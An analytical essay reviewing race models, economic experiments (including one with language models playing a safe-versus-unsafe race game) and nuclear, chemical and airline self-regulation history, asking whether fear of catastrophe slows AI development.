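*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that lasts many rounds. A safe developer pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves faster, at speed *v*, but if it ignores safety throughout the race, it has a probability *p* of a setback that destroys its gains. Developers earn a small benefit each round. The first to finish wins a large prize, and developers who finish first together share it.

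Han and colleagues calculate which behaviour becomes common over time in a race where developers tend to imitate those who earn more. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round.

When the finish is close, the prize outweighs everything else. If it is worth 100 per round at the safe speed, *v* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.6, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Two safe developers get 50 each. Two unsafe ones finish sooner, which raises each share to 75, but they keep their gains only 40 percent of the time, so each expects 30. An unsafe developer racing a safe one expects 40 percent of 150, or 60, and the safe one gets none of the prize.

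In general, developers do better together by being safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But safe behaviour spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), the point at which a developer would choose safety if it thought its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Han and colleagues call the range between these values the dilemma zone, where individual and collective interests conflict. When *v* is 1.5, the zone runs from a risk of about 33 percent to about 78 percent.

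Fear may therefore have little effect until it crosses a threshold. If developers raise their estimate of the risk from 40 to 70 percent, they have much more to lose by racing, but unsafe developers still do better than safe ones. The threshold rises as the unsafe developers' speed advantage grows. If they are three times as fast, safe behaviour spreads only when the risk is above about 89 percent.

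Inside the zone, with *v* at 1.5, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 67 percent. Above that they form an assurance game, because a developer no longer gains by being unsafe if its rival is safe. A developer that trusted its rival to be safe would then choose safety well before the risk reached 78 percent, so even fear too weak to change conduct directly can make an agreement easier to keep.

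If the finish is very far away, the benefits from each round matter more than the prize. Safe developers then do better at the same 60 percent risk, and at low risks developers may be more careful than is good for them. The distance to the finish matters for the claim that powerful AI will make companies cautious, because a striking advance may persuade a company both that the technology is dangerous and that the prize is close. In this model, the second belief favours haste. Pachocki and Amodei, for instance, both came to fear recursive self-improvement because it seemed near.

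The model describes a threat to the firm better than it describes existential pressure. A developer in the model can lose only its gains from the race, whereas a catastrophe would also take what it had before. Han and colleagues report that their results hold even when rivals share the setback, but a safe developer that is losing to an unsafe one has few gains to lose. They also measure social welfare by the benefits to developers, which leaves out people outside the race who would die in a disaster. That is why they can call risks below 33 percent an "innovation zone", in which regulation may do harm.

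The amount of unsafe behaviour also depends on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the same game on networks where a few developers have many rivals and most have few. Unsafe behaviour becomes much less common on these networks, and rules aimed at a well-connected minority may influence everyone else. There is almost no improvement on networks where everyone has the same number of rivals. Frontier developers are closer to this case, because there are only a handful and nearly all compete with one another.

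### The least worried developer

Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are speeding up their AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in global catastrophe, even though standard investment theory predicts delay when a technology is very uncertain.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) offers one explanation. In the model, each developer decides how strictly to limit its technology. Looser limits make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown threshold they cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. Unlike in Armstrong's model, every developer has a product in use, so the risk of catastrophe depends on the developer with the loosest limits.

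A developer that sets tighter limits than its rivals lowers its chance of winning without reducing the danger. All developers therefore set the same limits in any equilibrium in which they do not randomise. How strict those limits can be depends on the developer that values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe. If three of four companies became terrified and the fourth did not, the limits would not change.

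Polborn works out an example in which risk rises in proportion to looseness. Let *N* be the number of developers and π the value of winning to the least worried one, measured against a catastrophe that costs 1. A third number, α, describes how strongly looser limits improve a developer's chance of winning. In the safest equilibrium in which developers still show some restraint, the probability of catastrophe is

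1 / [1 + *N*²(1 + π/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)απ)].

Suppose there are two developers, and the harm from a catastrophe is ten times the value of winning. When α is 3, a developer with limits 10 percent looser than its rival's has a 57 percent chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe under the formula is about 7 percent. When α is 30, the same difference gives it a 95 percent chance of winning, and the risk is about 42 percent. With α still at 30, the risk falls to about 27 percent if both developers come to fear catastrophe twice as much, but stays at about 42 percent if only one does.

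Fear can help a good deal in this model, but only if the least worried developer feels it too and small advantages do not decide the race. When α is high enough, the only equilibrium is for nobody to show any restraint, however little they value winning. This is also an equilibrium at lower values of α, because a developer that tightened its limits alone would gain nothing. Polborn hopes that developers will settle on the safest equilibrium.

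The value of π can change under pressure. Polborn quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, who first thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. That view would make π zero. But Compton later agreed to continue the project after calculations put the chance of destroying the earth slightly below his limit of about three in a million. Polborn considers such precision a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model.

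The models differ on whether more rivals make a race riskier. In Polborn's model, the risk is highest with two developers, as long as the gain from winning is no greater than the loss from a catastrophe, because a developer that loosens its limits is less likely to win against many rivals. With α at 30, going from two developers to five lowers the risk from 42 to 32 percent. But *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that more firms make the race riskier. In that model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. The newer model seems closer to the situation of companies that have to divide chips and staff between speed and safety.

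Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to harm it more than help it. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that left the race would still suffer in any catastrophe but would lose its chance of the prize. Someone like Coxon can therefore be right that developers fear their own work, even if all of them are rational.

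Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm has more to spend on precautions, but above the critical number of firms they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few developers.

The same model gives some support to acting alone. If one firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its rivals slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This is the opposite of the fear that a careful company would just let a rival take the lead. But rivals have to believe the commitment, which is difficult when a company judges its own compliance and can revise its policy.

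### Safety gains that encourage speed

If danger holds developers back, making the technology safer may let them go faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, examines this possibility in a race between two states. Both learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by *e*.

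In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. Both states use the most powerful version of the technology at every stage if it has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind may wait. Above 20 percent, the leader may wait too. Safety researchers who cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because states would start using a technology they had been avoiding. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

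The effect ends once both states use the most powerful version at every stage, and further safety improvements then only help. When enmity is higher, states tolerate more danger before they hold back, and the example with enmity of 0.6 has the same pattern at higher levels of risk.

Anthropic's original scaling policy could also have led to risk compensation. If safeguards had improved only somewhat, the company might have ended up taking more risk once it was allowed to train the next model. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the danger substantially.

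In this model, fear can restrain states even when neither is ahead, because a state that holds back may learn enough to use the technology safely before its rival causes a disaster. In Armstrong's model, nobody learns anything by waiting. Amodei's belief that an extra year or two would greatly improve alignment is therefore important to the case that fear can slow a race.

A close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the weaker state's technology works fairly well, that state may gamble on a version it barely understands while it is behind but still has a chance. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance with less risk. If it is hopelessly behind, it gives up, so overall risk is often lowest then.

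If the leader slows down, a follower that had given up could start taking risks, or a desperate one could take fewer, depending on how far behind it is. This complicates the idea that America can safely use up part of its lead. Stafford and colleagues favor reducing enmity over simply helping or hindering one side, because reducing enmity never increases the risk in their model.

### Assumptions that fit AI companies badly

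Most of these models have a single finish line, but AI companies release new systems every few months, and a company that falls behind may soon lead again. A company in second place can also make good money, which makes desperate gambles less attractive. Recursive self-improvement might create something more like a finish line, if one developer's AI improved so fast that nobody could catch up. Leaders who believe this will happen soon have more reason to behave like the teams in Armstrong's model.

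Leads can also change. Followers can catch up by distilling a leader's models, without cutting corners on safety, so a leader that slows down might keep more of its advantage than the formal models suggest.

Disasters in the models come all at once and usually end the race. Armstrong's teams never have a small accident that frightens them into being careful, so the model can't be used to test Sutskever's prediction that this would happen. It also leaves out harm done before the race ends, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

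The teams in Armstrong's model also know exactly how risky their choices are, which no AI developer does. Those in Polborn's model face an unknown threshold but agree on the odds. Real decision-makers, such as Trump and Hubinger, disagree enormously about the odds. In Polborn's model, a developer that underestimates the danger would probably have much the same effect as one that cares too much about winning, so a confident company could set the pace for worried ones without being any more ruthless.

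The models assume that safety only sets a company back in the race, though customers sometimes reward it. They also treat each company as a single decision-maker, which leaves out employees who resign or sign petitions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of the Han model on people. They add that real races involve regulation and concern for reputation.

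The equilibria assume that teams can't make a binding agreement. Armstrong and colleagues note that better coordination could let teams agree to leave the equilibrium. For rivals who know they are equally capable, such an agreement may be the only way to escape it, since no amount of fear makes either team more careful on its own.

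## How people in experiments respond to danger and to rivals

The players in formal models always work out their best move, but real people may be more frightened, trusting or careless. Researchers have used games played for small sums of money to study how people behave. In some games a player races a rival, while in others everyone in a group loses money if the members don't give up enough of it to prevent a disaster. Danger restrains people much more in the group games, but mainly when they know the exact threshold for disaster.

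### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and paired them. Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw what the other had done. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival that chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 against a rival that chose Unsafe.

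Each race lasted at least five rounds. From then on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which would be the last. The company that had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

The danger was a setback that only the winner could suffer, and it wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk. This maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent and stayed the same throughout the race. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

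Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, putting them on record before they collected the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. To measure that attitude, they asked each participant to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

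The results supported neither prediction. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. Participants chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. People who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe than those who took the certain 28 points.

Participants were not noticeably more careful in the 90 percent version than in the 60 percent version, even though it was more dangerous. A winner who chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time had about a 50 percent chance of a setback in the 90 percent version, compared with about 34 percent in the 60 percent version.

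The payoffs may partly explain this. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the maximum risk is 90 percent. If both players always choose Safe, each gets 59 points. If one player chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize by half a step and has only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so their expected payoff rises to about 99 points. A player can therefore gain a lot by being slightly reckless against a careful rival, even at the highest level of danger, much as evenly matched teams can in Armstrong's model.

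Yet people also responded to danger less than one would expect from the payoffs. In Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model of the game, players tend to copy strategies that earn more. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that in the model's main version, the share of unsafe choices falls from 98 percent to about 2 percent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. Among real participants, the share did not fall at all. The model fits the human data best when its players are only weakly inclined to copy strategies that earn more.

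After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the version with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Participants in it chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than in the other two versions. This suggests that danger has some effect, but the comparison is weak. The researchers collected the new data later, and 69 percent of the new participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant in analyses that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

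### How players responded to their rivals

After finding no support for either prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Exploratory results like these need a new experiment to confirm them, because researchers who examine many patterns will find some by chance.

People responded most clearly to what their rival had just done. If the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of about 0.61 in the statistical model). A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then do so about 65 percent of the time. The estimated odds were 2.3 times as high in a simpler model but only 1.3 times as high in the preregistered one, where the estimate narrowly missed statistical significance.

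The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left the player's first choice out of the model. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

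Even if the pattern is real, it may have little to do with fear of falling behind. A player too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment for the round without risk, because only winners could suffer a setback. A real developer in second place could still suffer a catastrophe caused by its own AI.

Together, these factors leave most of people's behaviour unexplained. Pham and colleagues tried to predict participants' choices from the state of the race, but their predictions were only slightly better than a coin toss. The rival's last choice was by far the most useful predictor.

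People were also more likely to choose Safe after their rival did, which gives some support to Amodei's hope for a race to the top. But players in the experiment saw their rival's choice after every round, while companies rarely know how carefully a competitor is training its next model. If companies respond to one another as the participants did, false rumours like the one Pachocki hurried to correct could do as much harm as real carelessness.

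The experiment can't show how much competition itself adds to recklessness, because nobody played without a rival. It also can't test existential pressure, because only the winner bore the danger, and a player who lost had nothing to fear from the winner's carelessness. As in the earlier Han model, the setback is closer to a threat to the firm than an existential one.

### Language models in the same race

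Pham and colleagues, who include both original experimenters, put seven language models in the same game. Two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the other five were smaller models from OpenAI and Google. Each model played against a copy of itself, choosing Safe or Unsafe after reading a description of the rules and the state of the race.

The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe over the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time, close to the human average of 56 percent, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

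Some of the models responded to danger much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Gemini 3 Flash's unsafe choices fell from 100 percent to 54 percent over the same range. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12 and 15 percent of the time whatever the risk.

These models are not reliable stand-ins for executives. Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing how much the company's executive liked risk. Changing it from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In contrast, people's measured taste for risk made almost no difference to their choices. The models may have been acting out the character they were given.

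The seven models may also have misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly recalled the rules 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. Its choices also changed with details that should not have mattered, such as which letter stood for the safe option. The seven models may well have understood more, but a sensible-looking series of moves doesn't prove that they did.

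Finally, each model tended to repeat a narrow range of strategies, while people used all the common ones. Sixty records of one model playing the game are therefore more like a record of one person's habits than a sample of sixty people. Even GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was very close to the human average, used a different mix of strategies from people.

### A disaster that everyone shares

Experiments on climate change come closer to testing how people respond to a catastrophe that would harm everyone. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game in which six people received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had not contributed. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 90, 50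 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the game.

Most groups missed the target. Even with a 90 percent chance of disaster, only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reports a later experiment that repeated this version of the game.

The incentive to contribute differs greatly across the three versions. If everyone contributes a fair share of €20, each player is certain to keep €20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. Players who cared only about money would therefore do best to contribute nothing at the lowest risk, even if they could make a binding agreement. At 50 percent, they would gain nothing on average by reaching the target.

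Strong fear made success possible at 90 percent, but many groups still failed, and those failures are more worrying. Contributing was worth €16 more to each player than facing the risk of disaster, as long as the others contributed too. But nobody could reach €120 alone, and a player who expected the group to fall short had good reason to keep the money. This is the assurance game again, with six players.

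*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when members could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Cooperative players became more willing to keep investing after their group had fallen behind, but committed free riders did not. Communication helps in a climate game because generous players can make up for selfish ones. It would help less in AI, where the least worried developer could cause a disaster that everyone else had tried to prevent.

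### Knowing where the danger begins

In Milinski's game, everybody knew that €120 would be enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when people don't know how much restraint is needed. Their earlier research had found that uncertainty about a disaster's severity made little difference to cooperation, but that cooperation collapsed when people were unsure what would trigger the disaster. The new experiment measured how much uncertainty about the trigger a group could face and still cooperate.

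Barrett and Dannenberg divided 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy and contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group contributed too few, each member lost €15. Some groups knew they needed 150 chips to avoid this loss. Others knew only that the number was equally likely to be anywhere in a range centred on 150. Before contributing, the students proposed a target for the group and made non-binding pledges of how much they would contribute themselves.

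Another expensive chip costs a player €0.95, after the €0.05 it pays back. If the group is one chip short of a known threshold, buying that chip saves the player €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 20 chips, buying one more reduces the chance of disaster by only one in 20, which is worth €0.75. The player would rather keep the money and hope that others contribute. If the range is 10 chips, the purchase is worth €1.50, so it makes sense. Buying is worthwhile when the range is below about 15.8 chips, which is €15 divided by €0.95.

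The groups behaved much as this calculation predicts.

| Chips needed to avoid the loss | What one more €1 chip saves its buyer | Groups that certainly avoided the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
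| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version each had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss. With only slightly more uncertainty, every group suffered it. Students in every version faced the same loss and the same average threshold, so it is hard to argue that the unsuccessful groups feared the disaster less.

The results on pledges are especially relevant to AI developers' promises. The students made the same kind of non-binding pledge in every version. When the threshold was certain, nearly everyone contributed at least as much as they had promised, because breaking a promise could bring on the disaster. When the threshold was very uncertain, fewer than one in five did, because breaking a promise saved money and probably wouldn't change the outcome.

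AI is much closer to the uncertain case. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before its developers lose control of it, or how much alignment research would prevent that. Anthropic could not establish whether its models had passed its own threshold for biological weapons. A company and its rivals can each reason that their next training run will probably not be the one that causes a catastrophe, and each may well be right.

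By the same calculation, however, people can tolerate more uncertainty before cooperation stops being worthwhile if the loss is greater. With the widest range of 100, the last chip would be worth buying if the loss were more than €95 instead of €15. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test losses that large. Human extinction is far worse than losing market share, so fear of it could in principle hold developers back even if they knew only vaguely where the danger begins.

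But this works only if people believe in the danger. The students all knew the size of the loss and the range of the threshold, whereas Hubinger and Trump disagree about whether there is a serious danger. A large loss also doesn't create trust. In this game, it is always an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, however large the loss.

Barrett and Dannenberg describe the damage from crossing a tipping point as "a punishment imposed by Mother Nature". They conclude that when uncertainty weakens that punishment, people have to add their own. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer and enforces its rules with trade restrictions.

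A small penalty would sometimes be enough. When the threshold lies between 140 and 160, a chip costs €0.95 and saves €0.75, so a fine of slightly more than €0.20 for each missing chip would make it worth buying. When the range is 100 to 200, the fine would have to exceed €0.80. An agreement therefore has to rely less on punishment when developers have a greater fear of catastrophe and a better idea of what would cause it.

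### A warning halfway through

Sutskever expects developers to become careful once they see how powerful AI is. An experiment to test this would give players only a vague idea of the danger at first and let them learn more as they approached it. Barrett and Dannenberg's students played only one real round and never received new information. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a game in which a warning arrived halfway through.

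In one experiment, 240 people played in groups of six, and each person had $40 to spend over ten rounds. If a group's total spending fell short of a target, its members lost 90 percent of the money they had left. Some groups knew from the beginning that the target was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. At the start of the sixth round, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

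Hurlstone and colleagues compared how many groups contributed at least $120, the average target in every version. Nine of the ten groups that knew the target did so, compared with three of the ten that remained uncertain about it. Only four groups did so with the vague warning, and seven did with the precise one. The difference between seven and three isn't statistically significant with so few groups, but the precise warning significantly increased contributions in the second half of the game.

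This gives Sutskever's view some support, because groups that had begun under great uncertainty could still cooperate later, but only if the warning was precise. The Hugging Face break-in was probably closer to a vague warning, because developers could not learn from it how much more capable agents could become before such an attack was impossible to stop.

Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups contributed the $132, or $22 per person, that would have made them completely safe. The groups gave about $124 on average, which leaves roughly a one-in-three chance of disaster. They seem to have aimed for the middle of the danger zone.

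Hurlstone and colleagues also review experiments on other ways to help a group coordinate. In one, researchers gave players a target to reach by the middle of the game, which modestly improved their chances of reaching the final target. A limit on how fast AI may improve, like the one Amodei proposes, might have a similar effect. Developers could agree on the limit and know exactly where it is, even if they disagree about where the real danger begins. They would still need a reason to respect it, because passing it would not itself cause harm.

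### Danger and rivalry together

AI developers face both rivals who could win and a disaster that everyone would share, but the race experiment includes only the rival and the climate games only the shared disaster. The experiments suggest that people pay close attention to what others do, and that danger restrains them when everyone shares it and can see how to avoid it. A general sense that the stakes are high appears to restrain them much less.

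Combining danger with rivalry would probably make restraint harder. In the climate games, someone who contributes too little saves a few euros, and the others can make up the difference. An AI company that breaks an agreement might win the whole market, and its rivals could not remove the danger by being extra careful. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants often chose Unsafe when competing for a prize of only £2.

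The participants in these experimental games were strangers who could not punish anyone for breaking a promise. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and their leaders know one another. They can negotiate for months, hire inspectors and ask governments to enforce a deal, so they might avoid some of the failures seen in the laboratory.

The small sums involved also limit what we can learn about fear from the experiments. The race study took about 20 minutes and paid £2 plus a bonus of at most £5. A person who ignores a 90 percent chance of losing a couple of pounds might behave very differently if the danger were death. The participants had no career, fortune or sense of mission at stake either, and any of these could make a real executive more reluctant to slow down.

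Executives also decide on behalf of investors and staff, who can replace them. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) studied a version of the collective-risk game in which representatives played for their groups and could lose their position after each game. As the title indicates, people chose representatives who used extortion to make others cooperate. The leader of an AI company might similarly accept that the industry has to slow down, but try to make rivals give up more than the company does.

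## How other hazardous industries behaved under threat

Executives in other dangerous industries have faced this choice with their companies at stake rather than a few euros. American nuclear operators and chemical makers both had reason to fear that one careless company would ruin the rest, and both tried to police themselves. The nuclear operators seem to have done much better, mainly because they could see one another's failings and a regulator could close a bad plant.

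### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They feared that another accident anywhere in the country could turn the public and the government against every plant, even the well-run ones. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth history of the industry's response, takes its title from this predicament.

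In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it inspected nuclear plants. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. Every two years a team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying each site's data, then two weeks watching how people operated and maintained the plant. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to aim at ticking boxes. It passed useful lessons on to every other operator without naming the site they came from.

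INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room once a year and revealed every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. INPO had not given a 5, which meant a shutdown, since the late 1980s. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, as saying he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

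INPO also had the backing of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO kept its grades from the public but told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, repeat Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

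Insurance added some pressure. The blogger Jack Devanney, a fierce critic of the NRC, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators had to maintain about $660 million in cover, according to Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*. Most of it would have come from a charge of at most $5 million on every reactor in the country after a large accident. An operator would have lost far more if its own plant were destroyed, so Devanney exaggerates when he says that American law created a "suicide pact" by making the plants insure each other.

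Claims Journal reports that reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and over 90 percent in the three years to 2010. A plant that rarely breaks down is probably safer, though reliability doesn't guarantee safety. No American reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is weaker evidence of improved safety than it sounds. In *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, an NRC commissioner says in 1985 that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50-50. If that estimate was right, the industry had an even chance of avoiding such an accident over that period without any further improvement.

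POGO's title comes from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had buckled to industry pressure. The NRC was not always willing to confront the industry, so INPO may deserve more of the credit than a simple account of regulation suggests. But the NRC, better equipment and growing experience also changed the plants in those years, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects from INPO's.

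### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a company with a good record suffered along with the rest. Canadian chemical makers launched a code of conduct called Responsible Care in 1985, and in 1989 the main American trade association made it compulsory for its members.

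The code contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. A company had to keep reducing waste, for example, but King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could count. Companies assessed their own progress, and nobody outside had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that ignored the code, but it had never done so.

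King and Lenox tested the results on about 1,500 American chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report by law. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry.

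Firms that were dirtier than expected were more likely to belong to the programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. But that test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it had little power to detect a difference. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it down. The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report large reductions while doing no more than firms outside the programme.

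Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. Routine emissions are also a poor guide to the chance of another disaster like Bhopal.

It makes sense that a code without sanctions would attract poor performers, because membership makes companies look alike and the dirtiest company gains the most from that. After an accident, it can cite its membership as proof that it took care. If nobody checks, it gets this protection for doing almost nothing. An operator that joined INPO, by contrast, exposed its worst plant to inspectors and then to 25 other chief executives.

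The oil spill commission views Responsible Care more favorably, citing research that credits peer pressure, with executives from leading firms urging lagging firms to comply. But chemical executives had only a colleague's own report to go on, while nuclear executives could confront a colleague with a grade from a long inspection. American antitrust law also limited how far the association could punish its members, and AI companies face the same difficulty over a joint pause. The association later required outside audits, according to Basta, a writer for *Chemical Processing*.

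### Does financial pressure make companies less safe?

A company that is short of money might spend less on safety. To examine this, Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the operating margins (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their accident rates the following year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with an accident rate 7.4 percent lower. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would mean about 3.2 accidents per million departures instead of 3.4.

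Good management might explain both higher profits and better safety. Rose checked this by comparing each airline with itself over time, and the link between profits and safety became stronger. It was clearest among smaller airlines, and she found no clear effect among the largest. She suggests the largest airlines may have had easier access to money or stricter supervision.

In a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, according to BYU, where he worked. The chance of an accident was 7 percent lower for every 10 percent that an airline's results were above or below the target. Madsen thinks that people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realising it. If he is right, an AI company may be most careless just before a release that would put it ahead, rather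 than when it is losing badly.

Nuclear power offers a test of how market pressure affects safety. From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power on competitive markets. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with changes at the ones that stayed regulated. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses all fell under the new owners, although many people had expected them to cut corners and the reactors were producing more electricity.

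In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman attributes this to the cost of a shutdown. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour. Each day offline costs it $960,000 in sales and saves it little, because most of its costs are fixed. A month-long safety shutdown therefore costs nearly $29 million before repairs. A regulated utility had less to lose, since it could recover much of its costs from customers.

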